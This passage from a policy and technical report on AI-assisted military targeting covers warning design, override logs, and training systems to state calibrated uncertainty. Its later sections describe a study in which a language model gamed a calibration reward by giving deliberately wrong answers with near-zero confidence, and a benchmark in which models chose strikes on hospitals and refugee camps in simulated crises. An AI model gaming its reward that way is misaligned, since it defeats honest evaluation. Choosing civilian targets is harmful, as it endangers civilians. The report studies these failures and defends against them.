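False alarms can hide a true warning. Suppose a force proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 10 of them are really civilian. A broad warning marks 9 of the 10, but also 20% of the other 990. A narrow warning marks only 7 of the 10, but just 2% of the others. Staff have time to check 50 warnings and pick them at random.

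| | Broad warning | Narrow warning |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites it marks | 9 | 7 |
| Military sites it marks | 198 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 1 in 23 | About 1 in 4 |
| Civilian sites found if staff check 50 warnings | About 2 | 7 |
| Civilian sites found if staff check every warning | 9 | 7 |

The broad warning is the better detector, but staff who use it will find fewer civilian sites unless they can check more than about 160 warnings a day. An officer who checks 20 broad warnings may also find no problem behind any of them and stop checking.

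A system that discards its weaker warnings has a legal drawback, because it also discards doubts that a commander may have had a duty, and the time, to resolve. A better system would rank its warnings, interrupt the user only for the most serious, and keep the rest on a list that staff work through as time allows. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 10% at the hospital where all alerts looked alike.

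The notices in the American target databases seem to have been broad. When thousands of records carry the same notice, an officer can't tell from it which to check first.

### Too little time, and a demand for targets

One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed and reviewed dozens a day. He described his role as little more than "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With ten minutes for each name, 30 reviewers could finish in the same five weeks. Thirty reviewers is a small staff for decisions about 37,000 lives, so the 20 seconds reflected how many people the army assigned to the work as well as its urgency.

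In Iran, the rate was more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that this was ten times what American forces could process before Maven. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, giving every target a ten-minute review would keep 167 reviewers busy around the clock.

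On 16 September 2026, five witnesses told the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two academic or policy institutes.

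Speed can save soldiers' lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time it took to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Brennan still argues that analysts must know when to question the AI.

But some information about civilians takes time to collect, however fast the computer is. An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, and the head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds point out that nobody can speed up that kind of observation, because it takes as long as people's daily routines do. Old footage could not have replaced it in Kabul, where the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people were behaving.

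Commanders can make the shortage of time worse by asking for more targets. A reviewer who rejects a target then also lowers the number that superiors are watching. Another of +972's sources recalled superiors shouting "bring us more targets", and officers lowered Lavender's cut-off on days when they ran short of targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September hearing, sees the same pressure in the American campaign. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

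Whole organisations can also get used to ignoring warnings. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. The agency's rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that analysts routinely warned senior staff that records had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered the existing level of maintenance acceptable. If he is right, the officers who passed over the notices in February were following their superiors' example.

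### Five ways to make a warning harder to ignore

**A passive note** appears on the screen without requiring a response. It takes no time but is easy to miss. Lo and colleagues (2009) ran a randomised trial of notes that reminded doctors to order blood tests for patients on certain drugs. Doctors ordered the tests in 41% of cases with the notes and 39% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

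**An interruption** makes the user click before continuing. Most of the drug alerts that doctors override are interruptions, so an interruption guarantees only that the warning appeared on the screen. Interruptions work better when they are rare.

**A required written reason** makes users justify an override. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a trial with 248 clinicians who often prescribed antibiotics for infections that antibiotics can't treat. The software prompted clinicians for a reason and copied it into the patient's record, or entered "no justification given" if they left the box empty. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% with the prompt and from 24% to 13% in the control group. The estimated effect of the prompt was a reduction of about 7 percentage points. Clinicians probably took the prompt seriously because colleagues could read the record. If nobody will read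 the reasons, users can easily get past a warning by typing something like "known depot".

A second reviewer helps only if they work independently of the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of mistaken targets. Two who err independently would both miss 9%, but two who read the same screen and believe the same outdated record could both miss 30%. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow the machine's wrong advice and to miss events it failed to report. A useful second reviewer would therefore start from different material, such as new images and public maps, before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

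**A block until someone checks the site again** is the strongest remedy but has the most serious drawbacks. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of cases under the hospital's usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

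The equivalent in a strike would be a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city. A block therefore needs an exception, which a more senior officer should have to grant. Blocking a strike on a fixed building that poses no immediate threat does much less harm, because the military loses some time but the building will still be there after the check.

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing one ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. Others had to choose an answer first, ask to see the suggestion, or wait for it. The second group was less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

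This approach has drawbacks. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an army that chooses software by asking users what they like would tend to reject the safer versions. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. A half-minute wait for each of 1,000 targets adds more than eight hours of work. Asking approvers for an answer first can also make them more committed to a wrong one, so they should see the evidence on both sides before giving a view, and the system's recommendation only afterwards.

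None of these trials involved strikes, and a doctor who overrides an alert usually has the patient's interests in mind. The table applies the trial results to target warnings.

| Remedy | Cost | How it can fail | Where it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive note | Almost none | Users don't notice it | Minor doubts, and background for later checks |
| Interruption | Seconds | Users click through it out of habit | Rare warnings about new facts, such as people arriving |
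| Written reason | About a minute | Users paste a stock phrase that nobody reads | Any override of a doubt about target status |
| Second reviewer | Minutes to hours of staff time | The reviewer relies on the same record | Disputed status, or a high possible civilian toll |
| Block until a new check | The length of the check, and sometimes the target | Commanders grant exceptions routinely | Fixed sites with old or contradictory records |

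### Rules before and after Minab

American policy used to provide dedicated staff and procedures for addressing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan on 25 August 2022 and called protecting civilians "a strategic priority as well as a moral imperative" (*The Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, 2023). The programme was meant to help commanders understand the civilian environment, reduce risks, investigate harm and learn from it.

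The Trump administration has since dismantled much of the programme. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL, 2025) cited press reports in March 2025 that Defense Secretary Hegseth was moving to close it. ProPublica, drawing on more than a dozen current and former national security staff, reports that the administration also lowered the rank at which officers can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Together, these changes mean that lower-ranking officers can now approve attacks on more kinds of target, with fewer specialists to raise doubts.

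Central Command changed its targeting after the Minab school strike, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

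These changes address Maven's failure to flag the school, but they may not address the notices that officers did see. The Yeshiva World's summary mentions no rule about what a commander must do when Maven flags a target. Maven also can't correct the official databases, so an analyst who resolves a conflict on one screen could leave the wrong record in place for the next user. Some defence officials told Bloomberg they still feared that old intelligence would lead to deadly mistakes.

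The ICRC gives fuller advice on what should follow a warning. Stewart and Hinds recommend cross-checking any AI output against several sources and slowing decisions down where possible, at every stage, not just before final approval. They argue that planners come to understand a situation by working through it themselves, so speeding up the early steps doesn't simply leave more time at the end. In a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

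In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes that the military automatically suspend an AI system in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and approvals, and the military would publicly explain the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" used by software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. A suspension could backfire if staff kept attacking at the same pace with worse tools, so the rule would have to limit the missions as well as the software.

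In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering several narrower proposals. The Pentagon's main directive in this field covers autonomous weapons, and the House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change would require "some kind of governance" for such systems. Just Security compares six Senate bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's comes closest to a rule about warnings, because it would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. None of the six specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs.

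A separate bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Minab suggests a loophole, because the official target database was a non-AI source and wrongly classed the school as part of a naval base. A commander could have complied with the bill by checking a mistaken AI-generated target against that old error. The rule would protect civilians better if it required a source that is both recent and independent of the target record.

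Supporters of legislation also worry about how long any Pentagon policy will last. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can waive or "quietly" revise its own directives without Congress. What happened to the 2022 action plan supports this concern.

### What an override log would establish

An override log is a record of each warning, who saw it and what they did next. For the invented warehouse from the previous section, an entry might read:

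```
SITE 14, WAREHOUSE                       6 May

14:12:48  Warning     Last confirmed military use: 4 years ago
          Checks      Aid coordinator, 20 min; drone image, 5 min
          User opened the evidence: no
14:13:07  Decision    Override, by approving officer
          Reason      "Known depot"
15:00     Planned time of attack
```

An investigator could learn from these few lines that the officer had a specific warning, spent 19 seconds on it and did not open the evidence. Both checks would have fitted into the 47 minutes before the attack. The entry is relevant to what the officer knew and which precautions were feasible, the two facts that lawyers argue about most after a strike. A log could also clear an officer by showing that the warning never reached the officer's screen, in which case the fault lies with whoever designed or configured the system.

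Such a log could settle several open questions about Minab: whether officers saw a notice about the school's own record or one notice for a whole list, how the notice was worded, and whether anyone asked for a check. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern, and what happens to a target afterwards. It also says that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised doubts in 2019. A log of each revalidation would record who did it and what evidence they looked at.

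Investigators can compare many entries to tell a careless officer from a bad system. Suppose officers overrode 1,800 of 2,000 warnings in a month. Investigators could conclude little from that 90% rate alone, since most of the warnings may have been false. They could recheck a random 200 of the overridden cases. If 6 turned out to be civilian sites, then about 54 of all 1,800 probably were. If nearly all the overrides took less than 20 seconds, whoever the officer was, the cause is likely to be the workload or the warning's design. If one headquarters overrides twice as often as another that gets similar warnings, its commander should explain the difference.

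A log of warnings leaves out the cases a system missed, so investigators would also have to recheck some targets that raised no warning. The log also has to record which outputs came from software. The American military could not establish this for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, one of six that Just Security compares, would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions.

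Logs can also make officers defensive. If they expect punishment for every override, they may ask for fewer warnings or reuse a reason that reviewers have accepted before. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report honest mistakes, and armed forces could do the same while still prosecuting recklessness. Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because a log that only the responsible command can read will do little for the victims or for other commands. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Pentagon opened a second review of the strike on Barakat's vehicle in Syria after an NPR investigation, and never released the results.

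### Would better warnings save civilians?

Optimists argue that most civilian harm comes from ignorance, so better information will prevent it. CNA's finding that forces usually knew too little about the civilians nearby supports this. The ICRC accepts that AI could help commanders collect such information faster and make better decisions. Optimists can add that nobody has seriously tried to use AI this way, since another Just Security article finds that the Pentagon has no programme dedicated to AI tools for civilian protection or compliance with the law of war, despite its large spending on military AI.

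Critics reply that forces may use any gain in accuracy to attack more often. If 5% of 100 daily targets are wrong, the force attacks five wrong targets a day. If better software cuts the rate to 2% but raises the number of targets to 1,000, the force attacks 20. The rise in civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's arrival came mostly from the larger number of strikes, although the rules had changed at the same time. Information also helps only if it reaches someone who will use it, and at Minab it had been available for years. The hopeful view therefore holds only if commanders use better information to reject targets as well as to find them.

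A more pessimistic view is that displays of uncertainty will give legal cover to attacks that should not happen. An approver could point to a careful-looking card, a stated risk of 12% and a typed reason, and call the strike reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that such cover could also develop gradually. The legal standard for commanders is what is reasonable and feasible. If AI makes it normal to attack thousands of targets in a few days, courts and armies may come to regard brief checks as all that anyone could have done, and excuse the harm that results.

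But a recorded doubt can also be used against the person who ignored it. The UN mission's finding of recklessness depended on what the United States knew, and a log would be direct evidence of what each officer knew. Hiding the doubt would protect officers more, since they could say that nobody had told them. Who can read the log determines whether it serves as evidence against officers or as legal cover for them. The worry about legal cover is reasonable while the Pentagon keeps its Minab inquiry secret, but the remedy is to give outsiders access to the records rather than to show officers less information.

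Others argue that a commander's priorities matter more than anything on a screen. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", the regular result of an army's rules, procedures and training. Armies tend to blame bad soldiers, or soldiers who snapped. Devitt adds "cooked" soldiers, decent people whose organisation puts them in a position where they can hardly act well. An officer with 20 seconds per name fits that description. Priorities can also directly affect who is targeted. By moving Lavender's cut-off, officers changed who counted as a target without any change in the software or the evidence.

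This argument explains the known cases better than the others do, but information is still useful. A crew may care a great deal about civilians and still miss a family behind a wall. Warnings are also one way to convey a commander's priorities to a junior officer on a night shift. If a general orders a block on all fixed targets with unconfirmed records, that priority applies to every case, including those nobody has time to discuss. The general can also order staff to switch the block off, but requiring approval from a higher headquarters and logging the request would at least ensure that someone has to sign for the decision.

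## Training and testing systems to report uncertainty well

Rules about warnings protect civilians only if the software gives good warnings. The mock-up card for the invented warehouse depended on a system that could produce a sound probability that civilians were inside, a range for how many, a list of what nobody had checked and a useful next check. Developers can train software to produce each of these, and to abstain when its evidence is too weak. All the methods need past cases in which the true answer is known, and such cases are rare in war.

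### Scoring rules that favour accurate probabilities

Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights to improve the score, so the choice of score matters. A scoring rule is a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened. It is "proper" if stating the true probability gives the best score on average.

Some scoring rules that look natural are not proper. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilians are in a building. The table gives the average penalty for four stated probabilities under three rules. Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the Brier score is the square of that distance, and the log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

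| Stated chance of civilians | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Training on absolute error would teach the system to output 0%, although civilians are there nearly one time in three. The other two rules both favour 30%. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If the true chance is *p* and the system states *q*, the average penalty is

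*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The system can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the case is. It can only reduce (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

The Brier and log scores differ most when the estimated probability of civilian presence is small, which is also when a strike is most likely. If the true chance is 5%, the Brier score penalises estimates of 1% and 9% equally, while the log score penalises the 1% about 3.6 times as heavily as the 9%. The log score therefore suits estimates of civilian presence, where an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake. But a single wrong label in the training data can produce a very large log penalty, so developers usually cap it.

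### Ranges for the number of people

A different penalty, called quantile loss, trains a system to give the upper or lower end of a range. If the true count should exceed the upper end only 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.9 for each person by which the true count exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each person by which it falls below. If the forecast is 10 and there are 20 people inside, the penalty is 9. If the forecast is 20 and there are 10 people inside, the penalty is 1.

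Raising the forecast by one person reduces the penalty by 0.9 when the true count is higher and increases it by 0.1 when it isn't. These effects balance when the chance of a higher count is 10%, so training pushes the forecast to that point. Swapping the weights gives a lower end of the range that the count falls below no more than 10% of the time.

In the earlier example, each of eight families of five had a 25% chance of having stayed, for an average of 10 people. A system trained this way would give a range of 0 to 20. The penalty also discourages uselessly wide ranges, because an upper end of 500 would be penalized about 49 points on average.

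The range a system reports can only be as reliable as the cases used to train it. A system trained on ordinary blocks of flats would have had no basis for forecasting that 350 or more people were in the Engineers' Building in Gaza.

### Limiting how often the system misses civilians

A force may also want a promise about the finished system, such as that it will fail to warn about no more than 5% of civilian sites. Conformal prediction gives a promise of this kind about lists of possible answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to other errors. For missed civilian sites, it would work like this:

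1. Developers choose a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, such as the score for civilian use above which it gives a warning.
2. They collect sites that are known to be civilian and that the system did not train on.
3. They count how many of these sites the system misses at each setting.
4. They pick the least cautious setting at which (misses + 1) ÷ (sites + 1) is no more than 5%.

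The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next site will be a miss. With 199 test sites, the system can miss at most nine, because (9 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1) is 5%. With 19, it can't miss any. With fewer than 19, even zero misses would not meet the 5% limit, so the method uses its most cautious setting, which here means a warning for every site.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each growth on average. They set the cut-off using 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others. Across 1,000 random splits of the images, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

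The promise depends on the old and new cases being "exchangeable". *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Randomly divided medical images meet this condition, but wartime data can stop meeting it within days. Suppose developers set the cut-off before the fighting, and the system misses 5% of ordinary civilian sites. Displaced families then move into factories and depots, and the system misses 40% of these shelters. Once the shelters make up half of all civilian sites, the overall miss rate is 22.5%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that don't meet the condition, but no adaptation can allow for a change that nobody has measured.

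The method also requires that more caution never increases the error. This holds for the software alone, because a lower cut-off can only add warnings. It may not hold for the software and its users together, since officers who receive 200 warnings a day may check fewer of the true ones than officers who receive 30. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the real error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) partly solves this problem for stable procedures, roughly those in which adding or removing one case hardly changes the chosen setting.

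Even when both conditions hold, the 5% limit is an average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is taken over the choice of test cases as well as the new case, so a force with an unlucky set of test sites could have a system that misses more than 5%.

### When to abstain

A system abstains if it answers "unknown" instead of "military" or "civilian". Whether training encourages this depends on the marks for each outcome. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 9 and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

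*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is more than zero only if *p* is above 90%. At 95% an answer earns half a point on average, and at 80% it loses a full point.

Marking answers only as right or wrong has the opposite effect. Suppose a system assesses 100 sites. It has strong evidence on 60 and gets 95% of those right, and it has weak evidence on the other 40 and gets 70% of those right.

| | Sites answered correctly | Sites answered wrongly | Points if errors cost nothing | Points if errors cost 9 |
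|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 85 | 15 | 85 | −50 |
| Answers only the 60 with strong evidence | 57 | 3 | 57 | 30 |

Scoring for target status should penalize the two possible mistakes differently. Mistaking a school for a military site can kill children, while mistaking a military depot for a civilian site usually causes a delay or a missed opportunity. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong "military" loses 9, a wrong "civilian" loses 1, and "unknown" scores 0. The system then gets the best expected score by answering "military" when the chance that the site is military is above 90%, "civilian" when it is below 50%, and "unknown" in between. An answer of "unknown" would leave the presumption of civilian status in place.

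The rule also fails if the system's confidence is wrong. If the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, it will keep answering and lose an average of one point per answer.

### Learning to defer to a person

Abstaining helps most when someone else can judge the case better. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system to predict whether it or an analyst is more likely to judge a case correctly. A person still approves every attack, but the prediction determines which sites an analyst should assess from scratch and which can go forward with the system's assessment for the approver to question.

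Developers start with sites whose use is already known and record what analysts concluded about each one without seeing the system's answer. They then train the system to estimate its own chance of error and the analyst's, and to hand a case to an analyst when the analyst's expected error is lower by enough to justify the time.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sites are routine, and that the system misjudges 4% of them and analysts misjudge 10%. The other 20 have recently changed use, and the system misjudges 30% of these and analysts 12%. The system alone would make about 9 mistakes and the analysts alone about 10. If the system defers to the analysts on the 20 changed sites, the total falls to between 5 and 6.

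But the analysts' error rate depends on their working conditions. If they had ten minutes per site when developers collected the data but have 20 seconds in a campaign, they might be wrong about 35% of the changed sites. That would bring the total to about 10 mistakes, more than with no deferral. Deferral also prevents few mistakes if people and software tend to err on the same cases, as Zhang and colleagues found with workers predicting incomes.

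### Naming gaps and choosing the next check

Most data gaps can be reported without training, because ordinary code can list the date of each source and the databases that the system could not open. Training helps when finding a gap requires interpretation, such as judging whether a new photograph reveals anything about a building's use. Developers can create training examples by taking a site whose use they know and deleting one piece of evidence or changing its date to an earlier one. They can then reward the system for identifying the gap and lowering its confidence.

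The Brier score can also be used to rank possible checks. A calibrated forecast of *p* has an average score of *p*(1 − *p*), so the 60% chance that civilians are in the warehouse has a score of 0.24. On the card's assumptions, there is a 48% chance that the aid coordinator reports people there, which would confirm their presence and reduce the score to 0. Otherwise, the chance of civilian presence falls to 23%, which has a score of 0.18. The average score is therefore about 0.09 after the call, compared with about 0.22 after the drone image. The call reduces uncertainty almost seven times as much as the image but takes four times as long.

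A system could work this out for every check there is time for and suggest the best one. It should prioritize checks that could change the decision, because a check can reduce the score without affecting what the commander should do.

### Teaching language models to state uncertainty

Language models can learn from the same scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular tests of these models gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. They want this scoring in the tests that developers already compete on, because they think a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence.

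Kalai and colleagues also explain that some facts are easy to get wrong because a model can't learn them from patterns, as it can with spelling. A stranger's birthday is one example. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's first round of training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of its answers about birthdays. Whether a particular warehouse became a shelter last month is the same kind of fact. A model that has no current record of the building should look for one or abstain.

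Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence figure with each answer. Their reward is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is *p* and it states *p*, its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

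In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used questions that can be answered only by combining two paragraphs, which they mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which resembles a data gap. After ordinary training on correctness, the model's confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The new reward cut this error to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62% compared with 63%. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the error to 34 points.

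On six sets of unfamiliar questions, training with the new reward still beat ordinary training, but the confidence error was 21 points. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often high in absolute terms, and that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The 21-point error is the more relevant figure for military use because a war is likely to produce cases unlike the training questions.

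Small changes to the reward can make a model less accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, doubled the Brier penalty. An honest attempt with probability *p* of being correct then earns an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative if *p* is below 50%. A model can avoid this loss by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence near zero, which counts as perfectly calibrated and incurs almost no penalty. Among questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest was about 10%, compared with 21% under ordinary training, and accuracy on the easiest was 53%, compared with 63%. When Tan and colleagues removed the reward for correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

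Other researchers have had trouble getting the method to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt, with only light tuning, in which average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% through 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this happens because a model that nearly always states about the same figure rarely tries others, so training has little chance to reward them. In that paper, training the model on calibrated examples first improved the results of five training methods.

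These experiments mostly used small models, and larger ones may learn more easily. But systems still need testing, whatever reward they were trained with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Damani and colleagues' reward as an incentive, not a guarantee, because limited data, imperfect training and changed conditions can all leave a model poorly calibrated.

### A benchmark of targeting choices

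*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests how language models choose targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

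| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target | Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Strikes on civilian targets were rare among the up to 252 actions in a simulation, but the list of available actions labelled these targets plainly, with names such as "civilian hospital" and "refugee camp". The average assumed death toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall warns that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. Newer models have replaced the three models tested, so the lasting value of the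 study is its method.

The benchmark does not test uncertainty. The simulation gave every model the true identity of each target, and Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll based on a few historical attacks. None of the four metrics measures confidence, and Drinkall lists information uncertainty among the things the simulation leaves out. A model could therefore get a perfect score by never choosing a target marked "hospital" and still rely on an old record that describes a school as a naval building.

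A companion test could give a model a file on one site, with dated and conflicting evidence, and ask for the site's status, its confidence and the best next check. Testers, who would know the site's true use, could then add or remove a single item, such as a photograph of a playground, and measure whether the model's confidence changes as it should. Because harm rose in the later turns of Drinkall's study, testers have reason to repeat the test late in a long session as well as at the start.

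### When the record of what happened is wrong

All these methods compare outputs with outcomes. If the outcomes are false, better training makes a system better at predicting the false record.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 strikes harmed civilians but official reviews recognised only 100 of them. Judged against those reviews, a system that gives each strike a 10% chance of civilian harm will look perfectly calibrated, although the true figure is 30%. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards the system for stating the chance that harm occurs and a reviewer records it. The comparisons of official counts with findings on the ground in Iraq suggest that real gaps can be much larger.

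The problem gets worse when reviews are better in some places than in others. For example, strikes in two districts might be equally dangerous, but one district has journalists, working phones and a hospital that keeps records, while the other has none of these.

| | True chance of civilian harm | Share of harm that reviews recognise | Chance the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with journalists and phones | 30% | 80% | 24% |
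| District without them | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The system would make the isolated district look eight times safer. If commanders then attacked there more often, reviews would record hundreds more strikes with "no civilian harm", which would seem to confirm the forecast.

Labels for target status have the same weakness. If a reviewer counts a dead man as a fighter because the original file listed him as one, the record will show any mistake as a success. Developers might also use an official target database as the correct answers. A system trained on the old entry for the Minab school would have learned to classify a building with painted walls and three gates of its own as part of a naval base.

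Another problem is that forces usually learn what was inside a building only if they attack it. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives 100 buildings a 40% chance of civilian presence, and civilians are in 40 of them. Aircrews notice people at 30 of those 40 and call off the strikes. They attack the other 70 buildings, 10 of which have civilians inside. Even if investigators record every outcome correctly, the strike records will show civilians in only 14% of the buildings that scored 40%. Developers who trusted those records would lower the score to 14%. If a crew then relied on the new score and looked less carefully, the chance that civilians were inside would still be 40%.

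### Finding better answers to learn from

Independent casualty records can reveal harm that official reviews miss. Researchers can use two separate lists to estimate how much harm both missed. Suppose official reviews find 60 harmful strikes and an outside group finds 90, with 30 on both lists. The official reviews find a third of the outside group's cases. If they also find a third of all harmful strikes, the total is 180, of which 60 are on neither list.

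This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a strike more likely to appear on the other. But strikes that reached the news are probably more likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Outside groups can also make mistakes, and they have little evidence if an attack kills a whole family in an area without phones. Their records are still the best correction available for past strikes, provided developers estimate the share of missed harm separately for each kind of place. However, the records can't show what was inside buildings that nobody attacked.

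Developers can train and test estimates of target status on sites whose use someone has confirmed without an attack. Local officials or aid groups could do this for schools, clinics, depots and barracks in many countries. This approach avoids both false casualty records and the bias of including only sites that were attacked. The most valuable examples would be sites that have changed use, and testers could present the old record beside the newer evidence. But sites in peaceful countries may be too easy to classify, because nobody there is hiding equipment or sheltering in a factory. A good result on them is therefore a minimum requirement and does not predict performance in war.

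Testing the system on a random sample of proposed targets would come closer to real conditions. Before anyone decides whether to attack, a force could pick some proposals at random, watch those sites for longer than usual and ask local contacts about them. It would then learn about rejected targets as well as approved ones. This takes drones and analysts away from other work, and it can miss people who never go outside. But of the remedies discussed here, only this one directly addresses selection bias in the war where the system is used.

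Testers should also use data from dates and regions that the developers did not have. If they split one collection of images at random, pictures of the same building taken a week apart can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the system can succeed by recognising the building. It is fairer to freeze the system and test it only on later cases from somewhere new. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that failures in unfamiliar places can be hard to detect, because people can't easily inspect the basis for a model's decisions. The difference can be large even in a laboratory, as the rise from 3 to 21 points in Damani and colleagues' experiment shows.

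### How good targets for training go wrong

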